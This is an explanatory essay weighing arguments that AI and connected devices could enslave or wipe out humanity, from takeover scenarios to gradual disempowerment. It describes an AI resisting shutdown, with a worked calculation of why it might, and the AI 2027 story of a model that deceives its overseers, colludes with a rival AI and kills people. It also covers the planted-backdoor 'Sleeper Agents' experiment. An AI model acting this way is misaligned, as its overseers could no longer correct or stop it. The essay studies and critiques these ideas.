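# Whether connected devices and automated systems could lead to human enslavement or extinction

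## What the claim says and what its terms mean

The claim is that devices and automated systems now common in homes, workplaces, infrastructure and armies could eventually lead to machines ruling people or wiping them out. The three winners of the 2018 Turing Award, a leading prize in computing, disagree about the threat from artificial intelligence (AI). The Oxford philosopher Adam Bales notes in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024) that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio take it seriously, while Yann LeCun has called it "preposterously ridiculous".

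As early as 2015, an article linked warnings about AI to the spread of connected devices at home. But a television hijacked by a stranger, or an office where software handles the invoices, is far from a permanent catastrophe. Whether one could lead to the other depends a good deal on what "device", "automated", "slavery" and "extinction" mean, because an argument that works for one meaning often fails for another.

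### Devices, robots and AI agents

A connected device is a physical object with a processor and a network link, such as a camera, thermostat, car or pump. These objects make up the Internet of Things (IoT). Most have a sensor, and some also have an actuator, a part that acts on the physical world.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) shows how the parts work together using the example of a thermostat meant to keep an office within two degrees of 20°C. The sensor measures the air temperature, and the processor compares the reading with the target. If the room is too cold, the processor signals the actuator, here a switch that turns on the heating. The room warms, the sensor takes a new reading, and the loop repeats.

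None of that requires a network. A network connection lets the owner change the temperature from a phone and lets the manufacturer collect readings or send new software. Someone who steals the owner's password or finds a flaw in the software may be able to do the same. A botnet is a large set of hijacked devices under common control, and a worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to another without a person's help. How much physical harm an intruder can do depends mostly on the actuator. A hijacked camera can spy on a room and send hostile traffic to other computers, while a hijacked car could kill someone. Cars, factories and power grids are cyber-physical systems, meaning that software directs physical equipment.

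Counts of connected devices vary with what they include. The research firm IoT Analytics estimated that there were 21.1 billion at the end of 2025, with businesses accounting for 45% of the connections (Salivio, *Enterprise IoT hits USD $324bn as AI drives autonomy*, 2026). It put the 2024 figure at 18.5 billion and forecast 39 billion for 2030 (IoT Business News, *State of IoT 2025*, 2025). Another firm, Berg Insight, counted 4.2 billion at the end of 2025 (Advanced Television, *Cellular IoT connectivity revenues at €14.5bn in 2025*, 2026). That count covers only connections over cellular networks, so it leaves out devices such as a thermostat on household Wi-Fi. Three Chinese operators carry about 2.9 billion of those cellular connections, or some 70%. Carrying a device's traffic is different from controlling the device, but billions of devices depend on these three companies for their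 network connection.

Factory robots are far rarer. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) puts the world's stock of industrial robots at 5 million in 2025, up 9% in a year and more than double the number seven years earlier. Factories installed over 600,000 new ones that year, 59% of them in China. That is about one industrial robot for every 4,000 connected devices. The comparison is crude, since some robots are themselves connected and the robot count omits cars, drones and many other machines that can do physical damage, but most connected devices can't pick anything up.

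A lot also depends on what kind of software directs the network. An automated system is any machinery or software that carries out a task or decision without a person acting at each step. The term covers three quite different kinds of system.

Fixed automation follows rules that people wrote in advance. Examples include the thermostat and a robot arm that repeats one weld until an engineer reprograms it. Developers instead train an AI model on large numbers of examples, and it then works out responses to inputs that nobody listed beforehand. The definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which Chin and colleagues adopt, distinguishes AI by this ability to infer outputs from inputs. A model alone only returns an output, such as a paragraph, a label or a number. An AI agent is an AI model that plans and takes actions through software tools to complete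 a task. Asked to cut an office's heating bill, an agent might look up electricity prices, log in to the thermostat's account, write a new schedule, read the next day's temperatures and revise the schedule, choosing each step based on the result of the last.

An engineer can in principle write down everything a fixed automated machine will do, but nobody can do this for an agent, because the agent selects the steps. Chin and colleagues argue that a person sets a thermostat's goal, while an AI that behaves in a sufficiently goal-directed way can itself count as a setter of goals, whether or not it is conscious. A warning about agents would therefore carry over to thermostats, however many there are, only if agents or people could command them at scale.

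### Three senses of slavery

In ordinary speech, slavery means forcing people to work and taking what they produce. To enslave people in this sense, machines would need a use for human work and a way to force people to do it.

Political philosophers also speak of slavery where nobody is giving orders. They are concerned with domination, which means being subject to another's unchecked power. A slave with a kind master is still dominated, because the master is free to mistreat the slave. Bales cites the philosopher Philip Pettit for the point that the ability to control someone is enough, whether or not anyone uses it. By that standard, people could be slaves to machines that had never harmed or commanded anyone, as long as the machines could do so at any time and nothing prevented it.

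A third sense is dependence so deep that people cannot leave it, even if they have no master. Suppose a town's water pumps run only on remote software, and the last engineer who could work the valves by hand has retired. Nobody in the town works under threat, and the software may have no aims, but the residents cannot do without it. Chin and colleagues describe a version of this for humanity as a whole, in which many local decisions to delegate to machines, often sensible ones, add up to a loss of influence that may be irreversible. This process is called gradual disempowerment, and it happens without any machine seizing power.

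Evidence for one of these conditions is weak evidence for the others. A business that can't function without its scheduling software is dependent on it, but the software has not forced anyone to work, and it has no power over the staff unless someone has given it some. Writers who argue from "we rely on machines" to "machines will enslave us" are usually using "enslave" in two different senses.

### Extinction and disempowerment

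Extinction means that no humans are left. Disempowerment means that people lose effective influence over their own future, whether or not they survive and prosper. In *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, the philosopher Leonard Dung argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100, and he counts extinction as one example of permanent disempowerment. The broader term existential catastrophe covers human extinction and any permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

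Bales prefers to keep extinction and disempowerment separate, but he describes how each could lead to the other. Many decisions are now made by people who want humanity to continue. If AI systems without that concern made those decisions instead, one safeguard against extinction would be gone. Extinction would normally disempower humanity because no one would be left to make decisions, though he allows one odd exception in which machines carry out a plan that people left behind.

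Enslavement and extinction do not fit together easily. Forced labour requires living workers, so a machine whose goals required human labour would have a reason to keep at least some people alive, but that reason would not apply to a machine with no use for human labour.

Bales divides disempowerment into three forms. Domination, in his usage, is illegitimate power over people. The word "illegitimate" matters, because a basketball coach who directs a team with its consent and for its good has power over the players without disempowering them. An AI system that controlled weapons and forced people to work towards its own goals would dominate them. (Bales concentrates on power that someone actually exercises, since he thinks the merely potential kind would follow fairly clearly if AI systems ever became that strong.)

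Incapacitation is the loss of people's capacity to build a decent daily life, which includes getting food and shelter, forming relationships, and doing things they find meaningful. AI systems could cause it by buying up or seizing the land and energy that people need, even if they never tried to rule people or gave them an order.

Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the direction of civilisation. If AI systems determined how society developed over the coming centuries while people lived in comfort, those people would be disenfranchised but perhaps not incapacitated at all. Bales counts even the whims of a single dictator as human influence, so a tyrant who ruled through obedient machines would not have disenfranchised humanity, although nearly every human alive would be powerless.

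He also argues that AI systems gaining power would not necessarily mean people losing it, because power over others is different from power to do things. When one party dominates, another is dominated by definition. But several parties can gain power to do things at once, as when a researcher who cures a cancer gains wealth and her patients gain health. The usual argument that AI systems will seek power is based on this second kind, since money, resources and technology help with almost any goal. To conclude that humans would be disempowered, one has to add a premise, for example that the systems would take scarce resources from people or would find force more effective than trade.

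How many further assumptions are needed depends on the outcome. Bales thinks that large-scale incapacitation and disenfranchisement become more plausible if AI systems have "broadly scoped" goals, which extend over long periods and large scales and are never fully satisfied. He regards whether they will have such goals as an open empirical question, though his own guess is that AI will not seek power insatiably. He concludes that the most radical kinds of disempowerment would require extremely strong AI, the case for which remains speculative. In his paper, Bales assumes that AI systems gain great power and considers what would follow, so the paper can't be evidence that they will gain it.

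### Control without commanding every system

Most writing on the subject uses "loss of control" for a state in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop a system that affects them. Chin and colleagues object to starting with control of machines, arguing that people care about things like food, shelter and company, and that controlling machines matters only so far as it helps secure them. They define control as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not inevitable, and then to achieve them reliably. By this definition, people don't control the sunrise, because it happens anyway, and the winner of a fair lottery didn't control winning, because nobody can win one reliably.

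On their account, control has four requirements. People must be able to set goals and change them. They need a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting, like the thermostat's. They also need what the early cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby called requisite variety, meaning enough capacity to counter the disturbances they face. A heater too small for the building lacks it, however good its sensor. Finally, the goals of the various parts must fit together. A delivery company can control its deliveries without steering each lorry, because the drivers' aims fit its own well enough.

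Humanity could therefore keep control of what it cares about without directly controlling every AI system, roughly as the company does without holding the steering wheel. People can also lose control without any machine gaining it. For example, courts swamped with AI-generated false evidence would struggle to find out the truth even though no AI had taken over a court.

One of the paper's examples is the payments company Klarna, which gave much of its customer service to an AI assistant. The assistant handled a reported 2.3 million conversations in its first month. Quality then fell, especially in unusual cases, and the chief executive conceded that cost-cutting had gone too far and promised to rehire staff. In the paper's terms, Klarna had lost requisite variety. It could still notice the problem and change its goal, which is why it changed its policy.

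The framework is useful for asking who has lost control, and of what, but it is a conceptual proposal in a preprint, and its examples illustrate the definition without testing it. The definition is also very broad. By the paper's account, people can lose control through AI far below superintelligence, the level at which a system would far exceed people at nearly all intellectual work, and such losses have existed for a long time. Under this definition, a bad quarter in customer service and the end of human self-government differ only in scale. The reassuring half of the argument also does not cover every case. If a system were far more capable than people and pursued something they did not want, people could not counter it, and keeping control of the food supply would require controlling, or at least aligning, the system after all.

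### Four views and four disputes

There are four competing views. The first is that AI systems could seize decisive power against human resistance or without human knowledge (a takeover), and that people would not survive. This view depends on misalignment, a difference between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users intended. The second is that people would gradually hand over control without a takeover. The third is that some people would use machines to rule over others. The fourth is that connected and automated systems pose ordinary dangers, while enslavement or extinction is speculative.

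They part on four points:

- whether software outside human control could live in connected devices and act through them;
- whether machines in power would need human labour, or could reach self-sufficiency, the ability to power, repair and reproduce themselves without it;
- whether people can take back control they have delegated;
- how far today's automation is from catastrophe, and what the published probabilities of one are worth.

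## The view that machines could seize control and people would not survive

Predictions that machines would take over are about as old as electronic computers. In 1951 the British mathematician Alan Turing wrote that "at some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control". *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) includes this passage in a timeline of early arguments. Later writers described how machines could take control, what role networks and weapons could play, and why people might die even if no machine had the goal of harming them.

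### From Good to Hawking

The statistician I. J. Good proposed the mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at all intellectual work. Because designing machines is intellectual work, this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

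The documentary maker James Barrat points out that writers who quote the passage often drop that condition. They also tend to leave out the paper's opening claim that the survival of man depends on building such a machine early. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, Barrat reports that Good later changed his mind. In a 1998 biographical note for a computing award, Good wrote in the third person that he now suspected "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He thought international competition would stop people from preventing a takeover, and he compared humanity to lemmings. The note gives this one reason for his change of mind but no new argument about machines.

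Kevin Warwick, then professor of cybernetics at Reading University, added networks and weapons to the argument in his book *March of the Machines* (1997). In *Come in humans, your time is up*, an article published the day after the book, Warwick (1997) argued that more intelligent machines would dominate people, just as people dominate other animals because they are more intelligent. He conceded that a network could take over only things like banking and trade unless it had physical reach, which weapons would give it. An intelligent defence system might fire before the enemy did, and its owners could not switch it off without leaving themselves exposed. He thought the Internet was already too big, and people too dependent on it, for anyone to turn it off. He concluded that people should be ready for "a life of slavery", with human farms and perhaps human pets.

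One chapter of the book, which was reissued in paperback in 1998 as *In the Mind of the Machine*, imagines the year 2050. Fehlinger (1999) transcribed part of the chapter for a mailing list in *Re: MEDIA: Professor cyborg*. Machines keep people as labourers for jobs on rough ground or in awkward spaces, work them for almost 16 hours a day from the age of 12, and send them to an incinerator when they wear out, usually before 30. They gas people who live in the wild. In this scenario, the machines both enslave and kill people because they keep only those they can use.

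Warwick's reasoning depends on intelligence bringing dominance, but he never precisely defined intelligence. According to Times Higher Education's *Slaves of the machines*, he argues in a later book on the subject that intelligence still has no commonly accepted definition or measure. That makes it hard to say when machines would be more intelligent than people, or why that would give them power.

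Stephen Hawking's warning in December 2014 reached a far larger audience. The physicist had been asked about his new speech system, which used a basic form of AI to suggest his next word. The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* quotes him as saying that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". He said it would redesign itself ever faster, and people, limited by slow biological evolution, could not compete. This is the same explosion that Good described. The BBC report also quotes Rollo Carpenter, creator of the chatbot Cleverbot, who expected people to stay in charge for "a decently long time" but thought nobody could know whether a machine cleverer than people would help them, ignore them or destroy them.

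A year later, Hawking said that the real risk from AI was competence, not malice, in answers reproduced in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015). He gave the example of someone in charge of a hydroelectric project, who may have nothing against ants but will drown them if there is an anthill in the valley. Hawking's machines would harm people while pursuing some other goal, unlike Warwick's, which rule over people.

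### From greater ability to unintended goals

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give the most uncompromising version of this view in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Yudkowsky is the co-founder and Soares the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that has worked on the problem for two decades. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they argue that if superhuman AI is built, people will by default lose control of it. The Argument's critical review, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, finds three explicit premises in the book: that a superintelligence could destroy humanity if it wanted to, that it would almost surely want something that destroys people as a side effect, and that every existing plan for preventing this will fail.

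MIRI's *The Problem*, an online essay from the same year, sets out the argument step by step, starting with how capable AI could become. AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, started with no knowledge of the game and could beat any human player after three days. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and developers can add chips to a computer much faster than evolution can enlarge a skull. MIRI sees no reason for progress to stop at the human level, and expects AI that improves AI to speed up progress further.

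Go is a favourable example because a program can play itself millions of times quickly, whereas a chemist has to wait for each reaction. MIRI accepts part of this objection. It says a civilisation that thought ten thousand times faster than ours would not invent things ten thousand times faster, because experiments take time. It expects a superintelligence to get round the delay by planning carefully, as the designers of space probes do, and by working with very small machines or engineered microbes, which allow quick tests. That is plausible, but nobody knows how much time it would save. Forecasts of when such a machine will arrive have also been wrong. *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* quotes Good's view that someone would probably build one within the twentieth century. No one did, though that does not test the mechanism he proposed.

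The takeover argument can also be made without assuming superintelligence. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that AI systems no cleverer than people could take over if they quickly came to rival humanity in numbers and resources. It compares them to a huge and growing population of skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation over the Internet.

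The next step in the argument is that such systems would have goals their makers did not intend. Engineers adjust a modern AI model's network until its outputs score well, rather than writing goals into it directly. MIRI argues that this selects for good behaviour in training without determining what the system will pursue afterwards. MIRI compares this to evolution, which favoured whatever helped people leave descendants. One result was a taste for sugar and fat, which once led people to nourishing food but now leads many of them to junk food.

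The analogy shows that a selection process can produce something other than its target, but not how often engineers would fail, since they can inspect their results, change the method and train again. MIRI answers that tests cannot settle the matter. A system that can't take over may behave well because it has good goals or because it has no better option, and the two look the same from outside. MIRI cites the 2024 "Sleeper Agents" experiment, in which a model from the AI company Anthropic hid secret instructions during evaluations, as evidence of concealment. Because the researchers had planted those instructions themselves, the experiment is good evidence that training can leave hidden behaviour in place, but much weaker evidence that a harmful goal would arise on its own.

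According to Lawfare, Yudkowsky and Soares leave three questions open: how hard it is to give an AI system the intended goals, whether a misaligned system would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system.

### Why a machine might resist being switched off

Many people object that a machine has no drive to survive. A biologist raised this with Hawking in the 2015 exchange, arguing that living things compete and multiply because billions of years of selection made them that way, and that nothing similar shaped AI. Hawking agreed that a designed system could in principle have any goals. But, citing the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, he said an extremely intelligent system would probably develop a drive to survive anyway, because surviving and having more resources would help it achieve its other goals.

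Suppose, using invented numbers, that a system has a 90% chance of finishing its task if it stays on and no chance if it is switched off. There is a 50% chance that its operators will switch it off halfway through. If the system leaves the switch alone, its chance of finishing is 45%. If it can reliably disable the switch, the chance rises to 90%. The calculation doesn't depend on a fear of death or a wish to live, and it is the same whether the task is curing a disease or counting paper clips.

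The calculation also shows when the argument fails. If the operators caught nine attempts in ten and shut the system down each time, interfering would cut the system's chance of finishing its task to 9%. Disabling the switch improves that chance only if the attempt succeeds more than half the time, so a weak system focused solely on its task would do better to leave the switch alone. This is one reason why obedience in weak systems reassures MIRI so little. A system whose goal included stopping when told would have no reason to resist, however capable it was, but MIRI replies that nobody knows how to instil such a goal reliably.

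Alexander Turner and colleagues put this reasoning into mathematical form in 2021. In a simplified version, a system can end in one of four states. One is shutdown, and the system can reach the other three only by staying on. A goal is a ranking of the four states from best to worst, so there are 24 possible goals. Shutdown ranks first in six of them. For the other 18, or three-quarters, the best plan involves staying on. If staying on kept a hundred end states open, shutdown would be best for fewer than 1% of goals.

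That result applies to perfect planners and counts every ranking equally, but training doesn't pick goals at random. Developers are trying to produce goals that allow for shutdown, and the count can't be used to estimate how often they will fail. Keeping an option open is also far less extreme than seizing a power grid. Resources help with almost any goal, but often only up to a point. An agent told to book a flight by Friday has some use for money but no use for control of a continent. To predict a takeover, one has to assume the broadly scoped goals that Bales describes.

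MIRI argues that useful AI systems will have such goals, because people want AI that can carry out long, difficult projects, and a system can do that only if it keeps pursuing its goal despite obstacles. Its example is Stockfish, a chess program that always plays to win and changes its plan when an opponent blocks it. Yet Stockfish has never tried to stop anyone from closing the program, because its goal and its options are limited to the chess game. Persistence matters for a takeover only in a system that models the wider world and can act on it.

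In his 1997 book, Warwick suggests a different origin for a survival drive. If machines modify themselves, those that happen to develop a will to survive are more likely to resist being turned off. This process is closer to natural selection. No machine would need to reason about its goals, but machines would have to vary and persist without people choosing between them. As long as developers decide which systems to keep, selection should mostly favour those that follow instructions or appear to.

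### Whether takeover would mean extinction

MIRI describes three ways in which a superintelligence with the wrong goals could kill everyone without hating anyone. It could take the land, water, food and sunlight that keep people alive, because these are useful for nearly any other project. It would also have a reason to remove people as competitors, because they might build a second superintelligence with different goals. Self-replicating machinery could multiply until its waste heat and by-products made the Earth uninhabitable, perhaps within months.

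Each of these reasons supports takeover better than it supports extinction. To prevent a rival, a system would have to keep people away from advanced computers, but it wouldn't need to kill them unless guarding them was more trouble. The heat would come from self-copying industry that does not yet exist. A commenter in the online discussion *But why would the AI kill us?* guesses that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by between a billionth and a trillionth. Keeping the Earth habitable might slow its expansion by about a month. The commenter still thinks there is about an even chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths, but considers near-certainty unjustified.

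A system that cared about people even slightly would readily give up a billionth of its resources to spare them, but one that did not care at all would have reason to keep even that much. *Resources for Chapter 5*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, says that AI is unlikely to care about people even a small amount. The dispute about extinction therefore depends largely on whether training on human writing and human approval would leave a system with some concern for people. Neither side can measure that in a system that does not exist.

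Some people hope that machines would find it worthwhile to trade with people. Under the economic principle of comparative advantage, two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything, as long as each does what it is relatively best at. MIRI replies that the principle fails when the stronger party gains more by taking than by trading. People did not keep trading with horses after the car arrived, and slaughtered many of them for glue. Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, disputes the related claim that the strong have no reason to deal with the weak. Ants could do useful jobs for people, and the main obstacle is that nobody can explain the jobs to them, whereas people and AI systems can already talk to each other. Her argument shows that trade would be possible, but not that machines would gain more from trade than from force.

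If people were useful but force was cheaper than wages, the result would be the labour camps Warwick describes. Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect people to be useful for long. *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, a web page accompanying their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of chess, where a person working with a program plays better than a person alone but worse than the program alone. It adds that a superintelligence that wanted varied advice could do better by designing a variety of AI minds than by keeping humans. If they are right, machines would have no lasting reason to enslave anyone. This assumes machines could do without human workers, which the chess example cannot show.

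### What connected systems add

A system that only displays text can act only through its readers, but one connected to other devices has other ways to act. In *The World as a Robot*, Schneier (2023) observes that the Internet, with its sensors and actuators, now fits the usual definition of a robot as something that senses, thinks and acts. He writes that people have been building a world-sized robot without realising it, and that in 2023 they began to upgrade its thinking with language models.

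Different connected systems would help an AI take over in different ways. Control over electricity would give it leverage over everything that runs on it, including hospitals, water pumps and the data centres the AI itself needs. Vehicles and ports move food, fuel and machine parts. An automated laboratory would let it carry out experiments as well as propose them, which matters a great deal if slow physical tests hold it back. Weapons would let it use force. Household devices would add little beyond information, some computing power and the ability to cause a good deal of disruption.

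Besides taking direct control, an AI could work through people. *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, on Yudkowsky and Soares's website, says an AI could pay, trick or blackmail people into helping it, or simply ask, and compares this to crime bosses who ran their empires from prison. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, one of its chatbots, so many users demanded it back that some of the company's researchers were surprised. The episode shows that people can become attached to a system that was not trying to recruit them, though not that they would help one do harm.

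Connection also makes machines harder to turn off. Warwick said this of the Internet in 1997, and MIRI now says that shutting down leading AI services will become more costly as the economy comes to depend on them. MIRI suggests keeping critical infrastructure independent of AI while that is still possible. This part of the argument doesn't depend on machines ever having goals of their own, because an operator who relies on a system too much to turn it off has lost a safeguard, whatever the system is doing.

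### The AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027* presents these steps as a story with a timeline. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published it in April 2025 with Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own AI research. By early 2027 its models write code better than the best human programmers, and later that year a model called Agent-4 does AI research better than any person. China steals an earlier model and races to catch up.

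Then OpenBrain's safety staff find evidence that Agent-4 is misaligned and has been deceiving them, and a committee must decide whether to stop using it. In one ending, the committee slows down and people, or at least a small group of them, keep control. In the other, the committee keeps using Agent-4 out of fear of China, much as Good had predicted. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's goals instead of the company's. Agent-5 becomes an indispensable adviser to the American government and secretly reaches an understanding with its Chinese counterpart, and the two AIs present a sham peace treaty to their governments. In 2030 the resulting system kills nearly everyone with biological weapons and uses drones against the survivors.

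In the scenario, the AI kills people only after a rapid industrial build-up. In 2028 both countries set up special economic zones where AI directs the construction of factories and robots with little regulation. Companies convert car plants and are on course to produce a million new robots a month by the middle of that year. This projection is based on the Second World War, when American car makers switched to building aircraft and tanks, and on the assumption that superintelligent management would make the conversion even faster. A million a month is about twenty times the rate at which factories installed industrial robots in 2025, although the scenario's total also includes humanoids and vehicles. The AI gains its physical power from new machines that governments and companies choose to build for it, and home devices play almost no part.

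The story is useful because it lays out what would have to happen, and in what order, so readers can judge how likely each event is. It is not evidence that the events will occur. Its outcome also depends on several developments occurring together: AI research has to speed up sharply, the misalignment has to persist after it is discovered, the government has to press on, and the robots have to arrive on time.

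Kokotajlo and his co-authors have since revised the timeline of AI 2027. They never presented 2027 as certain, and Kokotajlo's own median estimate was already 2028 when the scenario came out. By the end of 2025, their revised forecasting model put the full automation of coding several years later than the original model had, and they have continued to update their dates in 2026. Those revisions mostly concern software, and the robot build-up has a separate timeline. If factories took ten years to do what the scenario has them do in two, a system that had taken over the computers would still need people to keep them running for most of that decade.

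## The view that people would hand over control by degrees

Warwick and MIRI describe scenarios in which machines take power from people against their will. Other writers think machines would not need to take power, because people would rely on them a little more each year, usually for good reasons, until people could no longer do without them or change what the machines did.

### Butler, Kaczynski and Harari

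Samuel Butler, an English writer then farming sheep in New Zealand, published "Darwin among the Machines" in a Christchurch newspaper in 1863, four years after Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. He described machines as a new kind of life, which people were improving far faster than nature improves animals. He thought people were already losing their freedom as a result, with more of them every day "bound down as slaves to tend" the machines. In 1863, this meant jobs such as stoking boilers and minding looms.

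Butler expected this slavery to be comfortable. He thought machines would need people to feed, repair and build them, and so would treat people roughly as people treat horses and dogs. He still called for the destruction of every machine, and said that if this was impossible, it proved the servitude had begun. But it would prove only that people depend on machines, as they depend on farms, and not that machines control them. Butler was at least half joking. Two years later he argued nearly the opposite, that machines are extra limbs. In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), the people of an imaginary country fight a civil war over machinery and destroy most of it.

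Theodore Kaczynski, a former mathematics professor whose bombs killed three people and injured 23, restated the argument for the computer age in his 1995 manifesto. Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, quoted the passage in "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", a 2000 article in *Wired*. Joy had found the passage in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil and saw merit in the reasoning before he learned who had written it. He condemned Kaczynski's crimes but felt he had to confront the argument.

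Kaczynski supposes that computer scientists build machines that do everything better than people. He says people would not hand over power on purpose, and the machines would not seize it. People would simply accept more and more of the machines' decisions, because those decisions brought better results. In time, running society would involve decisions too complex for people to make sensibly, and the machines would be in effective control. Nobody could switch them off, because "turning them off would amount to suicide". (He also considers a future in which a small elite keeps control of the machines.)

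Butler's machines depend on human workers, who could in principle bargain or strike. In Kaczynski's account, people depend on machines that do not need human workers. His conclusion follows fairly easily if machines do all work better than people and nobody has kept another way of doing it. But Kaczynski assumes that machines will be better, and he gives little reason to expect that nobody will keep an alternative, since a society that saw the danger could pay to maintain one.

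The historian Yuval Noah Harari gives connected devices a much larger role. In *Homo Deus*, published in English in 2016, he describes a creed he calls Dataism, which treats everything, including human beings, as a system for processing data. Its followers want to link cars, kitchens, farm animals and human bodies in an "Internet-of-All-Things". In one example, a refrigerator counts the eggs in its drawer and signals the chicken coop when more are needed.

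Harari uses the navigation app Waze to show how authority could pass to the systems that hold the data. The app starts as an oracle that answers a driver's question, and becomes an agent when the driver gives it a destination and lets it choose the route. Once nearly everyone uses it, it can prevent a traffic jam only by choosing which drivers to send down the faster road, so it is managing them. Harari warns that people who build the wider network to serve themselves could become components of it, and then mere data. He presents this as a possibility, not a prophecy. The example shows how a useful service gains influence over its users, but a city council could still regulate or ban the app. Anyone arguing that this would lead to permanent disempowerment must also explain why councils, parliaments and customers would lose the power to restrain such systems.

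### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) offer such an explanation in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people control them openly, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without people. Companies need workers, governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and cultures need people to make songs and pass on beliefs.

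People have power when their cooperation is needed, because they can withhold it. Workers can strike or resign, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Even a ruler who cares nothing for his subjects has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and fairly content, because their work pays for his army. If AI does the work, collects the revenue and staffs the army, he loses that reason. His subjects may still have a vote, but they have much less power to defend it.

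This could happen even if every AI system does exactly what its owner asks. It depends on an existing mismatch between what institutions reward and what people want. For example, a company may earn more by making its product addictive, but at present some of its employees stall, object or talk to a journalist. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to pursue such rewards more aggressively.

They also argue that losses in one area would speed up losses in the others, because economic power shapes politics and culture, which both shape the economy in turn. They conclude that humanity could lose its influence in an effectively irreversible way, which they count as an existential catastrophe even if no one dies.

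People could also die. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents a flowchart in which better AI leads to wider use, wider use displaces people from paid work, and people without pay can no longer afford what they need to survive. The last step holds only if nobody supports them. A rich, automated economy could easily support them, so it matters a great deal whether they would still have any say.

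### An insurer and a treasury

An example from an imaginary country shows how the change could spread from one firm to the state. An insurance company there employs 10,000 people. It starts using AI to draft letters to claimants, and staff approve each one. Then a rival drops the approvals for routine claims and cuts its prices by a tenth. The insurer has to do the same or lose its customers. Ten years later it has 500 employees, few of whom have ever assessed a claim. The directors still set the company's goals, but software drafts the options they choose from and compiles the figures they use. The staff can no longer stop the business by walking out.

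This country's government raises 100 billion a year in taxes, with 60 billion coming from wages, 15 billion from profits and 25 billion from sales. When most employers have done what the insurer did, wage taxes bring in only 20 billion. The government makes up the missing 40 billion by taxing the profits of the companies that own the AI. Taxes on profits now supply 55 billion of the 100 billion, and much of that comes from a handful of firms.

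A minister still wants votes, but she also needs revenue to pay the pensions she has promised voters, and losing two or three of those firms to another country would cost far more than a general strike. When the firms ask for lighter regulation, or for the contract to run the tax office and part of the police, she has good reason to agree. Once they run those services, the state employs fewer officials and police officers who might refuse an unlawful order.

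Meanwhile, people with less work spend more time with AI companions and AI-made entertainment and get their news from an AI assistant. A party that wants to reverse the policy must reach voters through services run by the companies it wants to restrain, and trade unions can't give it much money because they have lost most of their members. The party loses, which makes the next round of automation easier.

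The chain can break at several points. The government could take shares in the AI companies early on, so that the public received some of the profits. It could also agree on a common tax with its neighbours, which would make the companies' threat to leave less credible. Retired people are also a problem for the theory. They do little paid work, yet politicians in many democracies are afraid to touch their pensions because pensioners vote, so economic uselessness does not by itself make a group politically weak. A defender of the theory could answer that pensioners live in countries where the workers, officials and soldiers are all human and expect to grow old themselves. Nobody has yet seen what happens to voting rights in a country where this is no longer true.

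The closest real comparison is probably the oil state. Political scientists call a government that lives on income from oil or gas a "rentier state", and many argue that such governments bargain less with their citizens because they need less from them. Others dispute how strong the effect is. Norway stayed democratic after it became rich from oil, but its democracy was well established before it found the oil. If that explains why it stayed democratic, much depends on how strong a country's institutions are before AI takes over the work.

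### Slow dependence and sudden collapse

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI, describe a similar process that they call "erosion of control". In their account, an AI system begins with emails and administrative tasks, goes on to manage projects and departments, and finally runs supply chains too large for any person to follow. They focus on competition, in which companies that insist on human judgement fall behind. Armies face even more pressure, because one without automated defences could lose a war.

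As people lose the skills to run things themselves, switching the systems off would do more and more harm. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to the power grid, which no country could shut down without enormous harm. The comparison supports only part of their argument, because people who can't switch a system off altogether may still be able to direct it. People can't do without electricity, but engineers still repair the grid, regulators still set its rules and operators can still disconnect one part of it. AI would be harder to direct than the grid if it also took over the work of the engineers, operators and regulators.

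In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes two routes to existential catastrophe. In what she calls the decisive view, the catastrophe is one abrupt event, usually caused by a superintelligence. She quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who uses the word "catastrophe" for a single decisive event and excludes combinations of events that are bad in sum. In her own accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society's ability to recover until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

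The two routes also differ in how damage spreads. A superintelligence would reach nearly all parts of society and push them in one direction. In the accumulative case, many separate AI systems each damage a few areas, such as banking or the news, and the damage in one area worsens the damage in another. Society can partly recover along the way. She compares this to greenhouse gases, where each emission is minor but the total may change the climate irreversibly.

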